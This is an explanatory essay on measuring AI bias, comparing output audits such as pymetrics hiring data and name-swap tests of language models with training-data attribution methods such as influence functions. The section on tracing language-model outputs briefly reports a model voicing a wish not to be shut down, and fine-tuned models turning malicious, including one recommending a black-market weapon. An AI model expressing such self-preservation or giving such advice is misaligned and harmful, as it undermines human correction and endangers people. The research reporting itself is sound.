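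Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) judges answers to paired prompts. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of a policy and the other for an argument against it. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model had engaged with both requests equally well. Separate scores recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

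| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence. Each company also used its own model as the grader, and that grader could favour its own style of answer. To check this, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade answers. The two graders agreed 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with each other (85%). This makes simple favouritism less likely, but models trained on similar text may miss the same things.

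The two methods can produce different results for the same answer. Suppose one user asks a model for the case for stricter gun laws and another asks for the case against. The model argues both sides equally thoroughly and ends each answer with "Personally, I favour background checks for every buyer." The answers match in depth and quality, so they should pass Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but each would lose marks on OpenAI's because the model states a political opinion as its own. If the model left out the opinion but gave the first user eight careful paragraphs and the second two, a grader who saw each answer alone might find no fault with either, while Anthropic's paired test would show the difference.

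OpenAI's method suits a company that wants its chatbot to avoid expressing its own opinions, and Anthropic's suits one that wants people on both sides to get equally good help. Neither method mainly tests whether answers are true. A model that gave both sides equal space and respect when asked whether vaccines cause autism would mislead the person who asked.

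## The case for measuring outputs after deployment

A definition of bias specifies what to measure but not where to look for it. The argument for measuring outputs is that they are where bias harms people. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant, she misses out on the job whether the cause was a skewed dataset, a badly chosen threshold or a careless instruction to the model. An output audit measures the combined effect of all of these. Auditors don't need the training data, and they can test a developer's claim to have removed bias during training.

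Auditors use two main designs. The first compares a system's decisions about real people across groups. This measures what happened, but a gap doesn't prove that the system reacted to group membership. The second, the name-swap test, applies the sign-only test described earlier by sending the system the same case under two different names. A consistent gap must then come from the names, but the cases are usually invented.

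### Four million job applications

Researchers rarely see a hiring tool's real decisions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of such decisions from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers and had no power to edit or veto the research. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

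Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The rest were unlikely to get any further, since a position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

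It was reasonable to expect good results, because the games did not collect anyone's name, race or sex, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Its own researchers had also published selection rates that passed the four-fifths rule. The rates passed again when Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

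They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race. A position showed "adverse impact" on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |
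| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |

The last column corrects for chance, since some of these hundreds of tests would fail even if every model treated the groups alike. It applies a stricter standard so that, on average, no more than 5% of the failures are false alarms. The researchers treat the corrected figures as their main result but point out that a regulator investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected ones.

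By the stricter count, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black people. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. They are probably right about the totals, but the selection rates could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race perform differently from those who don't.

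The study also lacks data on how well anyone would have done the job, so it can compare selection rates but not error rates. It doesn't identify the cause of the gaps either. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and a friend had pointed out to her that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. She also noted that the models learn from each employer's existing staff, who probably aren't very diverse.

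The records also showed a second harm, which no single employer could have seen. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Applicants to pymetrics positions often got much the same assessment each time, because their game results stayed on file for 330 days and 42 of the models served more than one company.

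To find out whether some people were unsuited to all of the jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of 939 applicants. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people who applied only to related positions would have needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of a recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### What pooling hides

The pooled figures looked acceptable because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Bana gave the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose that equal numbers from groups A and B apply for each kind of job:

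| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Finance jobs | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Hiring for each job fails the four-fifths rule, against group B in the warehouse and against group A in finance, but the two groups' selection rates are equal when the jobs are pooled. An applicant from group A who wants to work in finance doesn't benefit from group A's higher selection rate in the warehouse.

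Pooling can also create a gap, as it did in the Berkeley admissions figures described earlier. It is therefore safest to audit outcomes at the level where someone makes the decision. Grouping even similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact at pymetrics. In computing and mathematical occupations, Black applicants had a passing overall impact ratio of 0.81, but 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact against them.

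### How many people an audit needs

Dividing the data by position leaves fewer people in each comparison, and small samples miss real gaps. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. If the two selection rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

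The 1.96 is the same significance threshold as before, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. To tell a selection rate of 50% from one of 40%, which is exactly four-fifths of it, an auditor needs:

n = [1.96 × 0.704 + 0.84 × 0.700]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 390

With only 30 people in each group, the auditor would detect the same gap about 12% of the time. The pymetrics records average about 90 applications per position from people who said they were Black. So for a typical position, the study could reliably detect only gaps larger than this one, and a position that passed was not necessarily fair.

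Small gaps take far more data to detect. Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 48% rate takes about 9,800 people per group, more than most employers will ever have for one job. Name-swap tests need less data because the applications in each pair are identical except for the name, so differences in ability cannot affect the result. If the two versions get different answers in 6% of pairs, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect a two-point gap.

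### Swapping names in language models

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications under different names. A language model can judge tens of thousands of these without taking up recruiters' time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran such a test on 14 models from eight developers, using 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

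GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave different answers for the two candidates in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of these and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white-named candidates. This gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that the earlier experiment with fictitious applications found among large American employers.

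None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. Most of the later models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for the old bias and then improved their corrections. One model is weak evidence about older systems in general. The results for newer models are more convincing because they come from many developers. They count against the common assumption that language models simply repeat employers' past discrimination.

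But these prompts were short and included little about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic detail could produce much larger gaps. They told every model not to discriminate, and with simple prompts the gaps between Black and white candidates were about two percentage points or less. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9 points.

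Asking these three models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's page contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting these phrases made little difference.

This experiment is some of the best evidence for auditing outputs. A model's training data was the same for every prompt, so inspecting that data would not have told an employer which prompt was safe. Reading the model's explanations would not have helped either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the sign of race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A manager who checked those files one at a time would have seen only plausible reasons. The researchers found the bias by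 comparing the two versions of each CV.

The result can also depend on which output the auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and DeepSeek, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Every model's estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for men than for women with the same work history, education and skills. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap was $899. An employer that uses models both to select candidates and to suggest salaries could therefore slightly favour women for interviews and then offer them less.

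The female versions also contained words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive", so the names were not the only difference. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Of the four models in this part of the study, three still gave men higher estimates when told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did so when told to act as a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, so much of it came from how the CVs described people.

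Language models are also sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with race or sex. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank CVs could react as strongly to other small edits as to a change in the candidate's apparent group. Counting how often a name swap changes the answer can therefore exaggerate bias. Checking whether the changes mostly favour one group corrects for this. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a small Llama model gave different answers in 15% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three percentage points. The differences that cancelled out are still a serious fault in a hiring tool, but they are not bias against a group.

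### Credit for quotations

Some biases are hard to test by swapping names because the question is about real people. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models credit authors equally for their words. Famous authors are easier to identify, so the researchers matched authors of different races and sexes by the number of Google results for their names. Their main dataset contains 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

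When the researchers asked the 11 models who had written each quotation, the best model answered correctly only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. When the models were asked to summarise the context of each quotation, but not to identify the author, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of the quotations from white men and 64% of those from Black women. The average gap between these two groups across all the models was 15 percentage points.

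The gap shrank to about four points when the prompt included the right author's name among five examples, though this measure also counted naming the wrong author. Much of the original difference therefore probably came from what the models had learned, not from a tendency to avoid crediting some groups. Google results are also an imperfect measure of fame, and an author with many results may still have written few lines that people quote. Even so, a reader who relies on these models will see white men credited more often. The hiring tests did not reveal this, since most of the recent models in them favoured Black candidates or treated both groups alike.

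### Do test results predict behaviour in real use?

The variation between tasks supports the main objection to testing language models, which is that a model's test score may poorly predict how it behaves in real use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checked this for stereotypes about men's and women's jobs by comparing short, artificial tests with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. In one of the short tests, the model read that a physician hired a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to work out who "he" was.

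Of three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all the short tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that wrote fair stories did not necessarily write fair exercises. The study covered only seven models, all now obsolete, but newer work has found a similar problem.

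Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten published or custom-made tests and ran them on ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests detected bias about sex and occupation. The other two, which use direct questions about stereotypes, found almost none because the models had learned to answer "unknown" or "equal". The tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Agreement between their rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), while random rankings would average 0.12.

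The direction of the bias depended on the test. The models tended to pick women when forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, but tended to follow stereotypes when they invented characters freely. In a similar test of social class, the models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between the men and women. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting refusals separately, because counting them as fair answers would reward a model for not answering.

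One possible explanation is that the models are now too similar to rank. To check this, the researchers added six weaker models. Several tests then ranked the models more consistently across question sets, but the tests still did not agree with each other, which suggests that they measure different things. With only 12 to 40 questions per test, the study cannot rule out weak agreement between them. Still, the results are a good reason not to buy one model over another because of a single bias score.

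A detail as small as a date can change how stereotyped a model's answers are. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested 13 models, and all of them gave more stereotyped answers when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. Changing the intended audience shifted some models' results by 13 percentage points and left others almost unchanged.

Defenders of output audits can reply that this objection applies to artificial tests, not to measuring outputs. The pymetrics study used data from the real decisions, so there was no need to infer real use from a test. Tests of language models can also come closer to real use, as Karvonen and Marks's did, although even their prompts left out detailed job descriptions.

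Invented text can sometimes stand in for real text when testing for bias. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) compares the two by swapping the names of politicians, companies and news sources in sentences whose wording already determines the right answer. Some sentences were written by a model, and others came from real news articles, social media posts and other texts. For Llama 3 70B, the biases in the two kinds of text were closely related, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the invented and real sentences set the model the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that a test on one task predicts behaviour on another. It also doesn't cover race or sex.

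Another approach is to watch how a model behaves in a discussion instead of scoring its final answers. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) examined how firmly eight models held to their positions and how receptive they were to others' views. The patterns were stable across three sets of fairness questions, which is an improvement on rankings that change with every test. But this stability is not yet evidence that the patterns predict what a model will do when a recruiter uses it.

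The objection is therefore a strong one against using a general benchmark to certify a model or rank it against others, but much weaker against auditing one system doing one job. An employer can run a name-swap test with its own instructions, advertisements and CV format, and repeat the test whenever any of these change. Once the system is in use, the employer can compare real selection rates for each position. Bana also recommends letting a random group of applicants through the first stage, regardless of the algorithm's recommendation, and seeing how they do. Like DWP's random sample of benefit requests, this would provide evidence that the pymetrics records lacked about whether the people the system rejects could have done the job.

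## The case for tracing bias to training data

An output audit can show that a hiring tool recommends too few Black applicants, but the right repair depends on the cause. Neither the researchers who studied pymetrics nor the journalists who studied Amsterdam's welfare model could fully explain the gaps they found. Examining the training records can help identify the repair. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, the engineer would have learned from them to replace the assessors' biased ratings instead of adding more women to his data.

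Developers can also trace bias in training data before they build a system, so they can fix a problem before anyone loses a job because of it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, point out that adjusting a trained language model often hides its bias from simple tests without removing it, whereas changing the training data gives more stable results.

### Removing one CV

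Suppose a hiring model scores each word by the share of past CVs containing it that led to a hire. "Netball" appeared on 10 CVs, of which 2 led to a hire, so it scores 0.20. "Rugby" appeared on 10 others, of which 5 did, so it scores 0.50. If mostly women mention netball and mostly men mention rugby, the gap of 0.30 puts women at a disadvantage, even though the model is never given anyone's sex.

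To find out how much a single CV contributes to the gap, the developer can delete it and calculate the scores again:

| CV removed | Netball score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One rejected netball CV | 2 of 9 = 0.22 | 0.28 |
| One successful netball CV | 1 of 9 = 0.11 | 0.39 |

Each of the eight rejected CVs therefore widens the gap by about 0.02, and each of the two successful ones narrows it by about 0.09. Training data attribution applies the same idea to larger models by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output.

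A developer can test the effect of deleting each CV from a training set of 20, but a language model trained on billions of documents has too many to test this way. Researchers instead count what the data contains, retrain the model on a few altered versions of the data, or estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining.

### Counting what the data contains

The least demanding approach is to search the data and read a sample of it. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) did this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The researchers used a classifier to find it in 12 public collections of text for training language models. It made up 0.0009% of documents in a collection limited to educational text, and between 0.007% and 0.18% in the others.

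Three native speakers with a background in linguistics then judged 1,054 of the texts, all from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. For 51% of the texts that contained features of the variety, they doubted that the writer was a native speaker. Most of the doubtful texts seemed machine-made, and others came from company social media accounts imitating the style. The judges also thought that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on which ones no more often than chance would predict.

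The study also found a cause that developers can change, the automatic filters they usually run before training to remove toxic or low-quality text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans, and 13 were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Collecting more of these texts would achieve little if the filter then removed them.

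The counts are rough. The classifier was trained on Twitter posts, and the judges found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts it identified with more than 90% confidence. Many of the texts it misidentified were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true shares may therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed many genuine texts. The researchers could not examine the training data of commercial models such as GPT-4o because developers keep it private. The counts also cannot show how the missing text affects a model, since a model's behaviour does not always follow its data.

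### Changing the data and training again

An experiment can test whether an imbalance matters. Trhlik and colleagues worked with a collection of 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has heard by age 13. Male terms made up 2.07% of it and female terms 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender swapped, so they would add "she is a doctor" for "he is a doctor". This balanced the collection but made it 59% longer.

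Adding text might have changed the model by itself, so the researchers trained a second model on the original collection plus as many randomly chosen duplicate sentences as there were swapped ones. Both models lost the same amount of performance. The swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only a little. The imbalance was therefore one of the causes of the bias. Counting words or testing the original model's outputs could not have established this.

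Experiments like this take a lot of computing time because each new version of the data requires another training run. Training BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so the researchers used a smaller model that needed just over 30. To check that it was a fair substitute, they applied six existing bias-reduction methods to both models. The resulting changes in bias and performance were very similar, with a correlation of 0.98.

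This is encouraging, but six methods is a small sample, and BERT fills in missing words instead of holding conversations. The researchers measured bias with short stereotype tests, and Lum and colleagues found that tests of this general kind poorly predicted what a model does in realistic tasks.

### How influence functions work

Retraining tests one suspicion at a time. A developer who has no suspect in mind needs a way to rank every document. Influence functions, a technique from classical statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one example were missing. For an example z in a training set of n examples, the estimated change in bias after removing z is:

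(1/n) × ∇B × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The last term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss L on the training example z. The loss measures how badly the model fits an example, and the gradient describes how the loss changes as each parameter changes. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so removing it would change nothing.

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, H, which describes how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves as the parameters change. The more sharply it curves, the more firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place, and the less the parameters move when one example is removed. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts an example's pull on the parameters into a change in their values.

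The first gradient, ∇B, describes how much the chosen measure of bias changes when the model's parameters change. A training example can have a large effect on the model and no effect on its measured bias if it changes only parameters that the measure does not depend on.

In the CV example, the netball score is the only parameter that matters. Call it θ, and let y be 1 for a hire and 0 for a rejection. Using a loss of ½(y − θ)², the gradient is θ − y, which is 0.20 for a rejected CV and −0.80 for a successful one. The Hessian is 1 and n is 10. The gap is 0.50 − θ, so ∇B is −1. The estimates are then:

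Removing a rejected CV: (1/10) × (−1) × 1 × 0.20 = −0.02

Removing a successful CV: (1/10) × (−1) × 1 × (−0.80) = +0.08

The true changes are −0.022 and +0.089, so the estimates are slightly too small but in the right order.

Most of the difficulty in larger models comes from the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a billion parameters therefore has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* explains that this size had limited researchers to using influence functions on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. In 2023, the company used approximations to apply them to a model with 52 billion parameters.

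### From stereotypes to newspaper articles

The clearest demonstration on bias comes from an older paper. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) studied word embeddings, a forerunner of today's language models. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. In embeddings trained on 20 years of New York Times articles, male words such as "he" were closer to science words, and female words were closer to arts words. This association scored 1.14 on a standard test, where zero would mean no association.

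Brunet and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much each article contributed to the measured bias. They treated some of the parameters as fixed, which made the Hessian manageable by splitting it into one small block for each word. They then checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. The r² between the estimated and actual changes was at least 0.985 in every setting they tried (1 would be a perfect match). Of the 40 sets chosen for their estimated influence, 38 changed the bias significantly when removed, compared with 2 of the 36 sets chosen at random.

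A reader could see why most of the influential articles affected the bias. One that reduced it was titled "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", and one that increased it listed new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so a search for the test words would have missed them. In a second experiment, on a simplified version of Wikipedia, removing the ten articles with the highest estimated influence reduced the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for ten articles chosen by a method based on counting which words appear together.

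Brunet and colleagues reversed the measured bias by removing 0.07% of the New York Times articles. They found that much of this effect came from the test, which averages over a short list of words, some of them rare in the newspaper, such as "hers". A few articles can greatly change a rare word's embedding, and this shifts the average. Removing articles also reduced bias in a different kind of embedding. When the researchers removed 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the collection, its bias on the same test fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

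### Repairing a classifier

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used attribution to repair systems that sort people into categories. One system classified people in photographs as old or young. If most old people in the training photographs are men and most young people are women, a model may use sex as a clue to age and do badly on old women and young men.

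Jain and colleagues estimated how each training photograph affected accuracy for each group in a smaller set of test photographs. They combined these effects into one score per photograph, giving more weight to the groups for which the model was least accurate. They then deleted every photograph with a negative score and retrained the model. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 56.7% to 75.6%, compared with 68.5% when photographs were discarded until the groups were equal in size. Giving more weight to photographs from small groups worked as well as the new method, but it required knowing the group of everyone in the training data. The new method required this information only for the smaller set.

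This method suits the goal of equal error rates because it looks for the training examples that cause mistakes in a particular group. But it counts any disagreement with the recorded label as a mistake. If the training data and the test set share the same faulty labels, the method will keep the examples from which the model learns the error. It also involved training 100 models, each on half the data, which is reasonable for a small classifier but impractical for a large language model.

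### Tracing what a language model writes

Recent studies of language models have mostly traced facts, style or harmful behaviour, not bias between groups. They show how well the methods work, but it is still uncertain whether the results carry over to racial or sex bias.

A basic problem is that influence functions can pick out training text that matches a response only in wording. Anthropic traced a response in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages were about survival and about AI with humanlike emotions.

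Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, addressed this problem by changing the first gradient in the formula. They measured how training examples affect a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a concept, such as malice, rather than how they affect one particular answer. In one case, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Standard influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the new method linked it to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

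To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, wrong answers to maths problems or objectionable opinions. Training on such material can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples by influence, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the models. Another model then rated the malice of the answers from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples always made the model much less malicious, and Concept Influence worked better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. With the insecure code, the malice score was about 1 after training on the whole dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on only the most influential examples.

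Bias in a reference letter or a story may lie in the tone of a whole passage. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, developed a method for such open-ended text. They take a passage a model has written and make two altered copies of the model, one more likely to write that passage and one less likely. They then compare how well the two copies predict each piece of the training data, and treat the pieces with the biggest differences as those that influenced the passage most.

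They tried this on small models trained on Wikipedia summaries and on old books. To score a method, they gave the model one more training step on the pieces that the method had ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the passage changed:

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
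| Keyword search | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Similarity of meaning | 43.5% | 29.9% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

Simpler methods were better at finding the single most important piece of training data, but the new method was much better at finding the 20 pieces that shaped a passage's style. The researchers also removed the pieces that the new method ranked highest and retrained from scratch. The resulting models predicted the original passages less accurately than models retrained without the pieces that the other methods had chosen. This tests influence directly, though the researchers tried it on only four passages. If stereotypes, like style, are spread over many sources, this kind of method should be better at tracing them than a keyword search.

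### The cost, and a cheaper rival

Even with approximations, these methods are slow. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. At that rate, scoring ten million examples would take more than four months. A shortcut that only checks how strongly each example activates the concept took 57 seconds. It failed to find the harmful maths examples in some tests but worked well on a real collection of conversations. Training on the safest 5% of that collection made a model as good at following instructions as training on all of it, and reduced its malice score from 2.3 to 0.8.

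A tougher objection is that an ordinary classifier may do the job better. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared the two approaches in a test of filtering out toxic and biased data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and had each method rank the examples. In a harder version, the harmless data also included polite refusals of toxic requests, which look similar to unsafe examples. A perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for a model with a billion parameters:

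| Method | Standard version | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity inside the model | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, which compares gradients | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Influence functions | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The look-alikes barely affected the classifiers but made the attribution methods much less accurate, often causing them to flag the refusals. A developer who wants to remove openly toxic text should therefore use a classifier.

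But a text can increase bias without being toxic. A safety classifier would not flag a list of scientists joining an academy, yet that list strengthened the stereotype in Brunet and colleagues' embeddings. Attribution is more useful when the text that causes a behavior doesn't resemble it. In another part of DATE-LM, which tested attribution of facts, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training data, for example from Microsoft to Google, to make matching words a less reliable way to find the relevant examples. For the same billion-parameter model, the best gradient method placed 58% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 24% for keyword search.

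The work required for tracing also depends on the amount of data. It is a serious obstacle to searching all of a large model's pre-training data, but much less of one for a bank with 50,000 loan records or a company checking the few thousand conversations it used to adapt a language model.

### Different methods, different culprits

Two training data attribution methods can trace the same output to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five kinds of training data. The methods used four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, and shared words.

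One measure was how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same source of information. When the sources differed, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on similarity of meaning. Gradient methods and methods based on similarity of meaning produced almost unrelated rankings of the data as a whole. The pattern was much the same for every model.

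Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company accused of using racist training data might run several methods and publish only a result that attributes the bias to something else. Their study does not show which method is right, because they compared the methods with each other and not with the results of retraining.

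If two methods attribute a bias to different documents, the developer can retrain the model without each set in turn and see which removal reduces the bias, at least if the model is small. Brunet et al., Kowal et al. and Berdoz et al. all tested their rankings this way. Without such a test, an attribution score is a reasonable way to decide which documents to read first, but weak evidence that they caused the bias.

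### Many small causes

A model's bias may not come from a few particular training examples. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of examples was critical to a network learning a concept. Anthropic, by contrast, found that a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer, though any one passage had only a slight influence.

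Deleting training documents may then achieve little. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

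Coalson and colleagues got much better results by targeting individual tokens, the words and parts of words that make up the text, rather than whole documents. Many high-scoring documents were mostly harmless but contained a few toxic words, while others scored highly only because of common words such as "the". The researchers left the documents in place and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens. This reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten, with little loss of fluency.

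In other cases, it helps to examine larger groups of records. Suppose the same recruiter had rejected six of the eight unsuccessful netball CVs. Each widens the gap by only about 0.02, so none stands out. But if the developer removes all six, two of the four remaining netball CVs are successful, the same proportion as for rugby, and the gap disappears. The six estimates add up to a reduction of only 0.12, because each assumes that the other CVs stay in place. Matlin and colleagues give the same warning about summing document scores. A developer who suspects a group of records should therefore remove the whole group and retrain.

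Even if removing the CVs closes the gap, that does not prove the recruiter was unfair, because removing any six rejected netball CVs would close it, whoever had rejected them. To find out, someone would have to read the files and compare the netball players the recruiter rejected with the rugby players the same recruiter accepted.

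## How well biased data predicts biased behaviour

If people could predict a system's bias from its training data, they could inspect the data instead of running some output audits. The experiments described so far, in which researchers changed the data and trained again, prove only that the data was one cause of the bias. To replace an audit, people would also have to predict the direction and rough size of the finished system's bias from the data alone. This is easy for the model that scored words on CVs, because it only copies proportions, but harder for larger systems, which do more than that with their data.

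### Adding stereotypes on purpose

In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained 243 small language models on Wikipedia text from 2018, 2020 or 2024. They added known amounts of stereotyped text to the training data, up to 1,000 sentences written by GPT-4o. The full 1,000 made up only 0.07% of the data. Eighty-one of the models were n-gram models, an older design that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous few words. The other 162 were transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

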